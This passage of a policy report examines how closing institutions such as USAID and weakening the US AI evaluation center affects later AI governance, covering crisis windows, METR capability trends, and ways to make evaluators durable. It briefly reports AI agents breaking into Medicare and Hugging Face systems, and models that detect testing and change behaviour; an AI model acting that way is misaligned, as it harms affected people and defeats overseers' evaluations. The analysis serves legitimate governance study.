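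After two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026, the United States promised $150 million. By then the department had quietly rehired some USAID disaster staff and restored some contracts, according to NPR's *U.S. pledges generous earthquake relief to Venezuela* (2026). Jeremy Konyndyk, who led USAID's disaster work under Obama, told NPR that the administration had clearly learned from Myanmar, but doubted whether it would keep up the help in the following months.

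Jim Richardson, who ran the State Department's foreign assistance bureau in Trump's first term, supports the reorganisation but also says the department is having to rebuild staff, infrastructure and processes like those USAID had, and that this "was all to be expected" (Gawel 2026, *State Building Up Former AID positions*). If so, the government has paid both to dismantle these systems and to replace them. The cost of the replacement is not publicly known.

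Some losses look permanent. *State Department scrambles to rebuild foreign aid workforce*, by the foreign aid news organisation Devex, found that only about 600 of USAID's 10,000 staff had moved to the State Department. In the Philippines, USAID Office of Inspector General (2026) examined 297 vehicles and other assets under eight awards. By the end of May 2025, USAID had approved giving away 253 of them, mostly because no other American agency could take them. Less than a year later, the State Department chose Manila as one of its 12 disaster hubs. Many of the assets may have been useless for disaster work, but the hub will have to buy anything it needs that USAID gave away.

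A determined government can hire skilled people quickly, as Britain did for its AI institute in 2023. The American case suggests that rebuilding is fastest when the skilled people still have jobs nearby. MFAN, a coalition that campaigns for effective foreign aid, welcomed the State Department's new hiring in 2026 but still saw significant gaps in staff and operations.

### When staff carry the work elsewhere

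Closing an institution does less harm when its staff and records have somewhere to go. The League of Nations was set up after the First World War, mainly to keep the peace, and had failed at that long before its members dissolved it in April 1946. But its technical staff also collected economic statistics and tracked epidemics, and much of that work continued.

In the summer of 1940, with German and Italian forces surrounding Switzerland, Alexander Loveday moved part of the League of Nations' economic department from Geneva to Princeton. His small team kept publishing statistics and studied how governments could avoid another depression after the war. The United Nations later took over the League's monthly statistical bulletin. One of Loveday's economists, Jacques Polak, joined the International Monetary Fund in 1947 and later ran its research department.

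The League's health staff began publishing a weekly record of epidemics in 1926. The World Health Organization took it over after its founding in 1948 and still publishes it. But the war damaged the reporting that the record relied on. The League's office in Singapore, which collected disease warnings from ports across Asia, had to close in early 1942 when Japanese forces advanced on the city.

The League's work survived partly because governments still wanted it and were building new organisations that could take it over. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures show that such transfers are fairly common. The League's staff also had time, since almost six years passed between Loveday's move and the League's formal end. USAID, by contrast, went from a spending freeze to closure in less than six months.

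Some former USAID staff also kept working after the closure. A former officer writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that when the agency's missions went dark, "our work did not". This is one person's testimony and doesn't show how much of the work continued. Former staff could take their know-how to charities and new projects, but they could no longer ask the Pentagon for aircraft to fly a search team to an earthquake.

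## Does losing institutions now make advanced AI harder to govern later?

The United States closed USAID in July 2025 and announced a new disaster bureau the following March. If a government can rebuild that quickly, losing an institution does lasting harm mainly when a crisis comes first. People who want to keep AI institutions think this is likely. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

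1. Governments will accept serious measures on AI mainly after a shock.
2. The crisis window that follows is short.
3. Capacity takes longer to build than the window lasts.
4. AI changes faster than earlier technologies did, so each month of delay costs more.
5. Capacity that is missing at the time of the shock will therefore be missing when it matters.

Wilkinson and colleagues come closest to making the first three steps. The fourth comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who study the pace of AI. They argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress could outrun normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

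### Do governments act only after a shock?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that international governance of AI is deadlocked and that perhaps only a crisis can change this. The United States can regulate its leading companies at home if it chooses, so it gains little from a treaty. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Smaller powers are wary of strict rules because they fear losing access to the best models. A crisis could make inaction worse for these countries than cooperation and weaken the vetoes that normally stop decisions.

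The crisis they have in mind would hurt all the major powers about equally, have an obvious cause, and occur in a field such as finance, where people already trust the experts. A disaster that governments could blame on a rival might produce nothing.

Chesterman writes more bluntly that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. But he cites the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an exception where action was swift. Tracing existing institutions back to the crises before them also makes crises seem more likely to produce change than they are, because it leaves out the crises that changed nothing.

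Governments have sometimes created AI rules and institutions without a crisis. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and it became law three years later without any AI disaster. Britain and the United States also set up their evaluators in a year without a crisis. But none of this limits what the United States and China may build, which is the deadlock Wilkinson and colleagues describe. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel. The attack was far smaller than the crises in the Chatham House study, and it may have been only one of several reasons for the agreement.

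The evidence therefore supports the first premise for binding limits that rival powers would have to accept, but not for national laws, testing agencies or warning systems, which governments have created without a disaster.

### How long is the window, and how long does capacity take?

Nobody seems to have measured how long crisis windows last. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties in five months, but the convention on reactor safety took eight years. Either the window lasted longer than the second premise implies, or governments can sometimes agree on difficult measures after it closes.

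AI may also produce several shocks. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare site and Hugging Face within about a month of each other. A government that failed to act after one incident could get another chance after the next, though people might be hurt in the meantime. The opportunity to act after any single shock may plausibly last only months, but the assumption that there will be only one shock is conjecture.

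The third premise holds for some kinds of capacity and not others. Britain built a working evaluator in about seven months in 2023, so a determined government with money can hire engineers within months. Law takes longer. The International AI Safety Report notes that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out, while AI capabilities improve markedly from month to month. Trust between governments can take longer still, as the failed attempts to restore inspections in Iran show.

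### What a delay means at the current pace

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

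If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of about 3.6 months, a government that took 12 months to rebuild an evaluator would miss about 3.3 doublings, and the newest models would have horizons roughly ten times as long. A 36-month delay would span ten doublings and multiply the horizon by about a thousand.

This is arithmetic on a trend, not a forecast. It doesn't mean AI will be a thousand times as dangerous in three years, or that governments will need a thousand times as many staff. Taken literally, the 36-month figure means a model could complete a task that would take one person nearly 14 years of full-time work, and nobody could test a model on tasks that long.

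The 12-month figure matters in practice because an evaluator that reopened after a year would find many of its old tests too easy and new ones of the same kind much more expensive to develop. METR measures a task's difficulty by having people do it. A task at today's limit takes a skilled person 27 hours, and one ten times as long would take nearly seven working weeks.

With computer chips, an earlier technology, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so it grew only about 1.4-fold during a year's delay. The comparison is loose because transistor counts and task lengths measure different things, but it fits the fourth premise.

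### What would break the trend?

The doubling time itself held up in a careful check. METR treats its estimate of how long people need for each task as exact, though it often rests on a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error either way would change the thousandfold figure to between about 550 and 2,200. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

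The horizons are much less certain than the rate of growth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that fails half the time is not reliable, and that success at programming is weak evidence of success at other work.

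The trend may also be confined to problems whose answers a computer can check, which models can practise by trial and error. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR's November tests included some tasks that required judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models produced useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

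Data from inside companies suggest shorter horizons. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is messier than any benchmark and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Fitting these four figures with an S-shaped curve like METR's gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is far below 27 hours, but the increase since March still implies a doubling about every five months. Naam finds much slower growth when the standard is 80% success.

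The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 months (rough estimate from OpenAI's figures) | 5 times | 28 times | 150 times |
| 7.2 months (half METR's pace) | 3 times | 10 times | 32 times |

Even the slowest row shows a large change in a year or two, so the case for avoiding delay doesn't depend on METR's exact figure. That case would be much weaker if progress stalled, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons it might. Each advance may be harder to find than the last, companies may lack the computing power or data for more experiments, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a new model can take three months or more.

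Progress could also speed up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI helping with the research.

Whether such a speed-up reinforces itself depends partly on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. When *r* is above 1, better AI adds research labour faster than new advances get harder to find, so progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, then after a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five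 weeks. A 12-month delay would then matter far more than the table suggests.

Those are large assumptions. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks full automation of AI research is likely to come sooner. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

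### Would capacity kept today still be useful?

The conclusion also assumes that an institution saved now would still be useful when the shock came. Rapid progress makes existing capacity outdated too. An evaluator's tests for the models of early 2025 are of little use for today's agents, and a new office with good staff could quickly catch up on that part of the work.

Other kinds of capacity last longer. A company's agreement to give testers access remains useful when its next model arrives. So do security clearances, contacts in foreign agencies, and the experience of people who have had to replace their tests several times. A government that closed its evaluator and reopened it during a crisis would have to rebuild all of these while the crisis continued.

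Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all became safer as regulators learned, which gives some reason for optimism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this but points out that improving institutions can still fall behind if the systems they oversee improve faster. The argument that losing institutions now makes advanced AI harder to govern later is therefore strongest for legal powers and working relationships, which take a long time to build and don't go out of date with each new model, and weaker for the size of an agency's technical staff at any given moment.

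### Is political will the real limit?

Many governments have had capacity and not used it. In 2020 many national leaders were slow to respond to the World Health Organization's warnings, while Britain's new cyber centre did well against WannaCry only months after it opened. This suggests that leaders can create an institution in time if they want one, and that they will ignore any inherited institution they don't want. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree, saying that whether governments use an agreement prepared in advance will still depend on political will at the time.

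Some American officials also say that cuts can make a government more capable, as DiNanno argued about the State Department's merged arms control bureau. If he is right, the number of closed offices overstates the loss.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators, shows how political will and preparation work together. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a full draft led by the United States was ready years before governments were willing to agree. The draft achieved nothing during those years, but it helped governments reach agreement sooner once they were willing. The British cyber centre also had a head start because it inherited staff.

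Waiting until a crisis to create institutions is also risky because it lets whoever is in power at that moment write the rules. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that very rapid technological change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they might use to capture institutions.

The objection is right that an evaluator can't make a president listen. But losing evaluators can still do harm, because a president who does want to act will need to know which model is dangerous and whom to call.

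### Does the lead in AI matter more?

The Trump administration's case rests less on efficiency than on Treasury Secretary Bessent's worry that China will get ahead. The strongest version of this argument is that a country can govern only the AI that its own companies build. If Chinese companies led, even well-funded American testers might have no access to the most capable models.

Chesterman's account gives the argument some support. He cites American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that a state can still shape frontier AI when it controls something developers need. The United States would lose much of that power if it lost its lead.

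But there is little conflict between pursuing a US lead in AI and keeping the US evaluation center. The center is small and relies on voluntary agreements, so weakening it saves almost nothing and removes little burden from companies. Leading the AI race also wouldn't close the gap between expertise and authority in Washington.

### Can a weak institution make things worse?

A poor evaluator might be more dangerous than none. Rost points out that oversight assumes an overseer can judge what it oversees. Some recent models notice when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and he argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. Ministers who trusted an evaluation that found no danger could let a dangerous model spread, when they would have been more careful with no evaluation at all.

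Weak institutions can also take up effort that might have gone into better ones. Wilkinson and colleagues worry that recent laws and voluntary codes reflect the deadlock without changing it. Mengesha and colleagues add that agreed thresholds can backfire, because governments may argue over whether a model has crossed one when they should be acting.

Closing an evaluator wouldn't remove false assurance, though, because the company selling a model would still tell ministers it was safe. A better remedy is for evaluators to publish what they could not test and how confident they are, which the US center can't do while the White House keeps its assessments secret. Weak early measures also don't always prevent stronger ones, since the IAEA's advisory guidelines helped governments write binding treaties after Chernobyl. It is less clear that the AI summits will lead to anything comparable.

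### Do early institutions fix the wrong rules?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies well to AI. A new technology is easy to control early, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to control once the harm is clear. Chesterman gives American examples of acting too soon. A 2001 moratorium set back stem-cell research, and a 1984 computer crime law, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse.

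AI rules have already begun to become outdated. Under some laws, whether a model needs closer attention depends on how much computing power developers used to train it. The International AI Safety Report notes that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may make those thresholds less useful.

This is a good argument against detailed early rules, but a weaker one against early institutions. A government can't notice that a threshold has stopped working unless it has people who understand the technology. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies keep a permanent team to track what AI can do, and that they plan for progress to slow, continue or accelerate. Such a team would be useful in all three cases. But officials can become attached to the rules they administer, so a government that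 keeps its experts may still fail to change rules that no longer work.

### Could others do the work?

A country might not be much worse off without a small government testing office if it also has expertise in its security agencies, AI companies and nonprofit evaluators. The National Security Agency already has a leading role under the June order. Companies understand their own models better than any official does. Nonprofit evaluators can hire without civil service pay scales, and METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, where it got data that almost no outsider had seen.

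METR's work also shows the limits of what a nonprofit can do. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that the information could help other AI developers, which is a fair commercial reason. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR was there by invitation, so Anthropic could also have refused it access.

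Chan and colleagues treat outside experts as an addition to government. They want developers to report standard measures of AI-driven research to governments and independent auditors, and they want funding for independent measurement. Existing reporting laws, which only governments can change, either don't cover companies' internal use of AI well or don't specify what to report. Security agencies have legal powers and skilled staff, but much of their work is secret, which makes it harder to share with foreign evaluators or the public.

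Other countries can fill part of the gap, as they have in the evaluators' network under British coordination. Wilkinson and colleagues think middle powers such as Canada, India, Singapore and Switzerland could offer neutral places to negotiate and use their control over parts of the supply chain. They also suggest regional crisis centres and shared forensic laboratories for countries that can't afford their own.

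This would preserve methods and scientific knowledge while the United States is disengaged, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the country the power to search an American laboratory or shut down its servers. The EU can keep a model off its market, but a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, may never reach that market.

### Could AI speed up the rebuilding?

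AI might also relieve the time pressure it creates. Chan and colleagues say it could speed up safety research and help societies adapt faster. They think protection could keep pace with the threat in cybersecurity, where both attack and defence are mostly digital. A reopened evaluator might use AI agents to write code, search incident records and draft procedures, completing in weeks work that once took a year.

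Some of the rebuilding would still depend on people. Legislators have to vote, security officers have to vet new staff, and foreign officials have to decide whether to trust them. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients, whereas viruses spread by themselves.

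Studies of public services suggest that AI helps most where institutions already work. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) found that AI systems performed well only in organisations that already had basic staff and routines. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a landslide-prediction model, which is useful only if the state can warn villagers and rescue them. These projects had little in common with testing frontier models, so they are indirect evidence.

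METR's own experiment is more relevant. An evaluator's most important job is to invent tests for abilities that nobody has measured before, and in November 2026 METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI models had designed. That could change within a few doublings, but someone would still have to judge whether a test written by one model was a fair test of another.

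## How can capacity be built to survive a change of government?

Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model is good, so a government that employs some of them has reason to keep them past the next election. It can protect them with laws, money, partners abroad or preparations for a crisis. The table compares ten methods, and its ratings are judgements based mostly on cases outside AI.

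| Method | Damage it mainly guards against | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Closure | Fairly good for US agencies | Harder for voters to change |
| Multi-year or pooled funding | Hollowing out through the budget | Moderate | Less control over spending |
| Larger permanent secretariat | Closure when members lose interest | Moderate; cause and effect unclear | Salaries; staff may defend a useless body |
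| Same function in several countries | Withdrawal; closure of one body | Moderate | Duplicated work |
| Technical networks below ministers | Breakdowns between leaders | A few cases | No authority |
| Treaty texts drafted in advance | Loss of negotiators' know-how; missed crisis windows | Two good cases | Staff time; drafts go out of date |
| Triggers and emergency mandates | Delay; leaders ignoring experts | Almost none for AI | Powers may outlast the emergency |
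| Joint exercises | Hollowing out that nobody has noticed | Mixed | Staff time; embarrassing results |
| Archives and staff outside government | Loss of know-how and records | A few cases | No legal powers; reliance on donors |
| Support from both parties and industry | Closure; change of mission | Suggestive | Often weaker rules |

### Statutes, budgets and staff

A statute makes an agency harder to close, although studies of American agencies disagree about how much it helps. The law could also protect the agency's work by giving the director a fixed term, setting a deadline for publishing findings, and letting officials withhold a report only if one of them signs a public statement of the reasons. A later government could still overrule the agency, but it would have to do so openly.

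The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is the bill closest to giving the US center a basis in law. The science committee voted on it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Transformer explains that some lawmakers see a conflict between the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth and the center's job of finding dangers.

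Jay Obernolte, the California Republican sponsoring the bill, called it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency" in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported a statute at the same hearing but wanted the center to focus on standards. In July, the day after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, he told Congress that the center needed more money for testing. The administration had stopped the center from publishing a month earlier, so support for a statute doesn't guarantee support for independence.

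Funding is a separate problem because Congress usually grants it one year at a time. The US center received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the center needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That period would cover the first months of the next presidency, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money.

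A determined US president can stop spending that Congress has approved, as USAID's cancelled awards show. Pooled funding gives more protection, because several governments pay into one fund and none can empty it alone. It works best if they pay in advance and no member provides too large a share. However, it gives each country's legislature less control over how officials spend its money.

A larger permanent staff might also help, since Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with more than 50 staff were much less likely to die. The network of public AI evaluators has no staff of its own. If each person cost $200,000 a year, 50 would cost $10 million, or $1 million for each of the network's ten members. Most members could afford that, but it equals the US center's whole yearly allocation. The network could start with a few people and see whether members found them useful.

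### The bills before Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Statute and $20 million a year for the US center | Passed committee in June; not law |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Statute for the center; standards coalition with allies | Introduced in the Senate in February |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators; power to suspend development | Introduced in July; Democrats rewriting it |
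| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Introduced in July |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Introduced on 10 November; in committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Investigations board for cyber and AI incidents | Introduced |

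Congress has until early January to pass its pending bills before they expire. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by the science committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them with the FRONTIER Act for a vote in December.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Any statute passed before January 2029 will therefore need some Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. H.R. 9363 looks more likely to get both than the FRONTIER Act, whose Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without Obernolte, her original partner.

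State AI laws let California investigate and sue when federal agencies don't act, so overriding them would leave the country more dependent on whoever runs the federal government. The original plan for the FRONTIER Act included a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. Trahan's new version would override only weaker ones. Companies object, with some justification, that following different rules in every state is expensive.

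### Sharing the work between countries

Several countries can do the same job, so that the work continues if one agency is lost. Suppose each of three evaluators had a 30% chance of losing its ability to test models over ten years. If those chances were independent, the chance of all three losing it would be 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice, one event could affect them all, such as pressure from Washington or a decision by an American company to stop sharing its models.

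Britain has already faced the second problem. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. Voluntary access doesn't become more secure when more countries depend on it, but a company might find it harder to refuse a joint request from several large markets than one from a single institute.

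Britain is trying to build such a group. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that this would not weaken ties with the United States, according to Reuters. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. Sharing that expertise would spread the institute's methods but not its staff, so the other countries would need their own engineers to keep testing if Britain lost interest.

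Technical networks below ministerial level can make such sharing routine. The Asia Society suggests a similar arrangement for the United States and China, in which expert bodies compare evaluations while security and diplomatic officials provide political oversight. Contacts between specialists attract less attention than summits and may survive a quarrel between leaders. But governments can order their specialists to stop, and a little-known network has few people to defend its budget.

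Wilkinson and colleagues would give the evaluators' network an operational role, with teams of experts from several countries who could diagnose a dangerous system together, as WHO teams do in disease outbreaks. They would start with countries that already share intelligence, because trust takes time to build. This is a sensible way to start quickly, but it leaves out China, which produces some of the most capable openly downloadable models.

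### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants its members to sign an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the date of the leaders' meeting as 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
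- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied itself. That crisis had hurt every major economy, whereas no comparable shock preceded the Compact.

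The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or weaken it. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Trump as writing in September that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. His administration prefers working with companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

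A signed Compact would probably be soft law. The G20 presidency passes to South Korea in 2028, and South Korea belongs to the evaluators' network, which gives some hope of continuity. The testing standards may be the most durable part if national agencies adopt them in their daily work.

In the UK, Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which a successor could abolish in a day. The government's latest budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, but the government has not published a figure for UK AISI alone. A cyber security bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the bill passes, removing that duty would take a vote in Parliament, so it would be better protected than the committee or the money.

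### Texts, triggers and exercises

A treaty text drafted in advance preserves negotiators' work after they leave. Such drafts helped with the Chernobyl conventions and the Kigali Amendment, though only once governments wanted an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fixing the core of an AI text early, including the main duties, the definitions and the way governments would check compliance. Separate modules would let negotiators add rules for the sector and kind of harm involved. Governments could discuss drafts informally at the Global Dialogue.

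Some preparations need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN technology office could write a procedure for incidents that cross borders. Both would take little beyond staff time, but someone would have to keep them up to date, because plans written for chatbots may be useless for AI agents.

A trigger is an event defined in advance that starts an emergency procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest triggers that would give governments powers to demand data from developers, temporarily restrict a system and contact other countries. They also want AI institutes to have a formal role in the response. This could narrow the expertise-authority gap, for example if leaders had to obtain an assessment before using their powers. But no trigger is fully automatic, because someone still has to decide whether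 the event has occurred.

Joint exercises test whether people and procedures still work, and can reveal early that a desk has no trained staff or that an official no longer knows whom to call. The evidence for them is mixed because governments often fail to fix the problems that exercises reveal. Britain's Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, found that the country was not ready for a severe one. The government had not carried out all the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. An exercise is therefore more useful if someone outside the government can publish its findings and later report on what has changed.

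### Keeping expertise outside government

Universities, nonprofits and local agencies can keep people and records together when an institution closes, as they did for the League of Nations' economists and USAID's search teams. A government then needs a quick way to bring the experts back. The BRIDGE AI Act would test something similar, a programme to bring specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories into CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

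Evaluators embedded in AI companies are a newer reserve of expertise. They have access similar to an employee's, so they can study models the company never releases. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have such access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A change of government doesn't end these arrangements, but, like METR's earlier work at Anthropic, they depend on the company's consent.

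Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access a legal requirement in an outline he published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes its other main parts:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
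- Models would have to meet safety standards before companies could advance them further.

The outline is not yet a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some safety experts think the outline would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a ban partly because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first.

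Rules for choosing evaluators would matter as much as access. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer and would use a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of those ratings proved far too generous.

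In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a section that would have overridden some state laws, saying the wording was not precise enough.

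Licensing evaluators also carries a political risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under-secretary of commerce would issue the licences, so a hostile administration could refuse them to evaluators whose findings it disliked. But without licensing, a company could hire an incompetent evaluator. An independent board whose members came from several parties and served fixed terms could reduce both risks, though it would be another body insulated from voters.

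### Support from both parties and industry

An institution is safest when no likely government wants to close it. In the United States, AI regulation has some support in both parties. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry and government to find out what happened when an AI system fails.

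Broad support doesn't make a bill a priority, though. Senators from both parties have also been trying to put the center into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that a version of their bill passed committee in 2024, but they had to reintroduce it in 2026. To keep both parties' support, sponsors may also leave out the strongest powers.

Industry support can help an agency survive under a government friendly to business. Two technology trade groups backed the Great American AI Act, while consumer groups and unions objected to its limits on state laws. But ties to a company can hurt, as they did when the White House removed Collin Burns from the US center. An agency that depends on one company for political backing would also struggle to convince people that it tests that company fairly.

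### When protection goes too far

Voters sometimes want an institution to change, and they may be right. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. A government elected on that issue has a fair claim to direct the agencies that deal with it. Strongly insulating those agencies from political change would let today's majority impose its priorities, including mistaken ones, on later majorities.

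One answer is to protect fact-finding and leave decisions to elected leaders. A government could choose which risks an evaluator studies and what to do about them, but it could not alter the results, and it would have to give reasons for withholding them. This division isn't perfect, because deciding what to test is partly political. When the British government told UK AISI to stop working on bias, it changed what the public would learn. But it announced the change, so Parliament and voters could object.

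Emergency powers raise the same problem more sharply. A government without them may improvise, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls on Anthropic's models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the department withdrew the controls at the end of June. The department reserved the right to reconsider. A power written in advance could have specified who decides, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

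International organisations also take on new powers in emergencies. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). In some, the new powers became permanent, and in others a backlash reversed or limited them. He found that the outcome depended mainly on whether supporters convinced others that the powers were proportionate to the danger, or critics convinced them otherwise. The organisation's design and the power of its member states mattered less.

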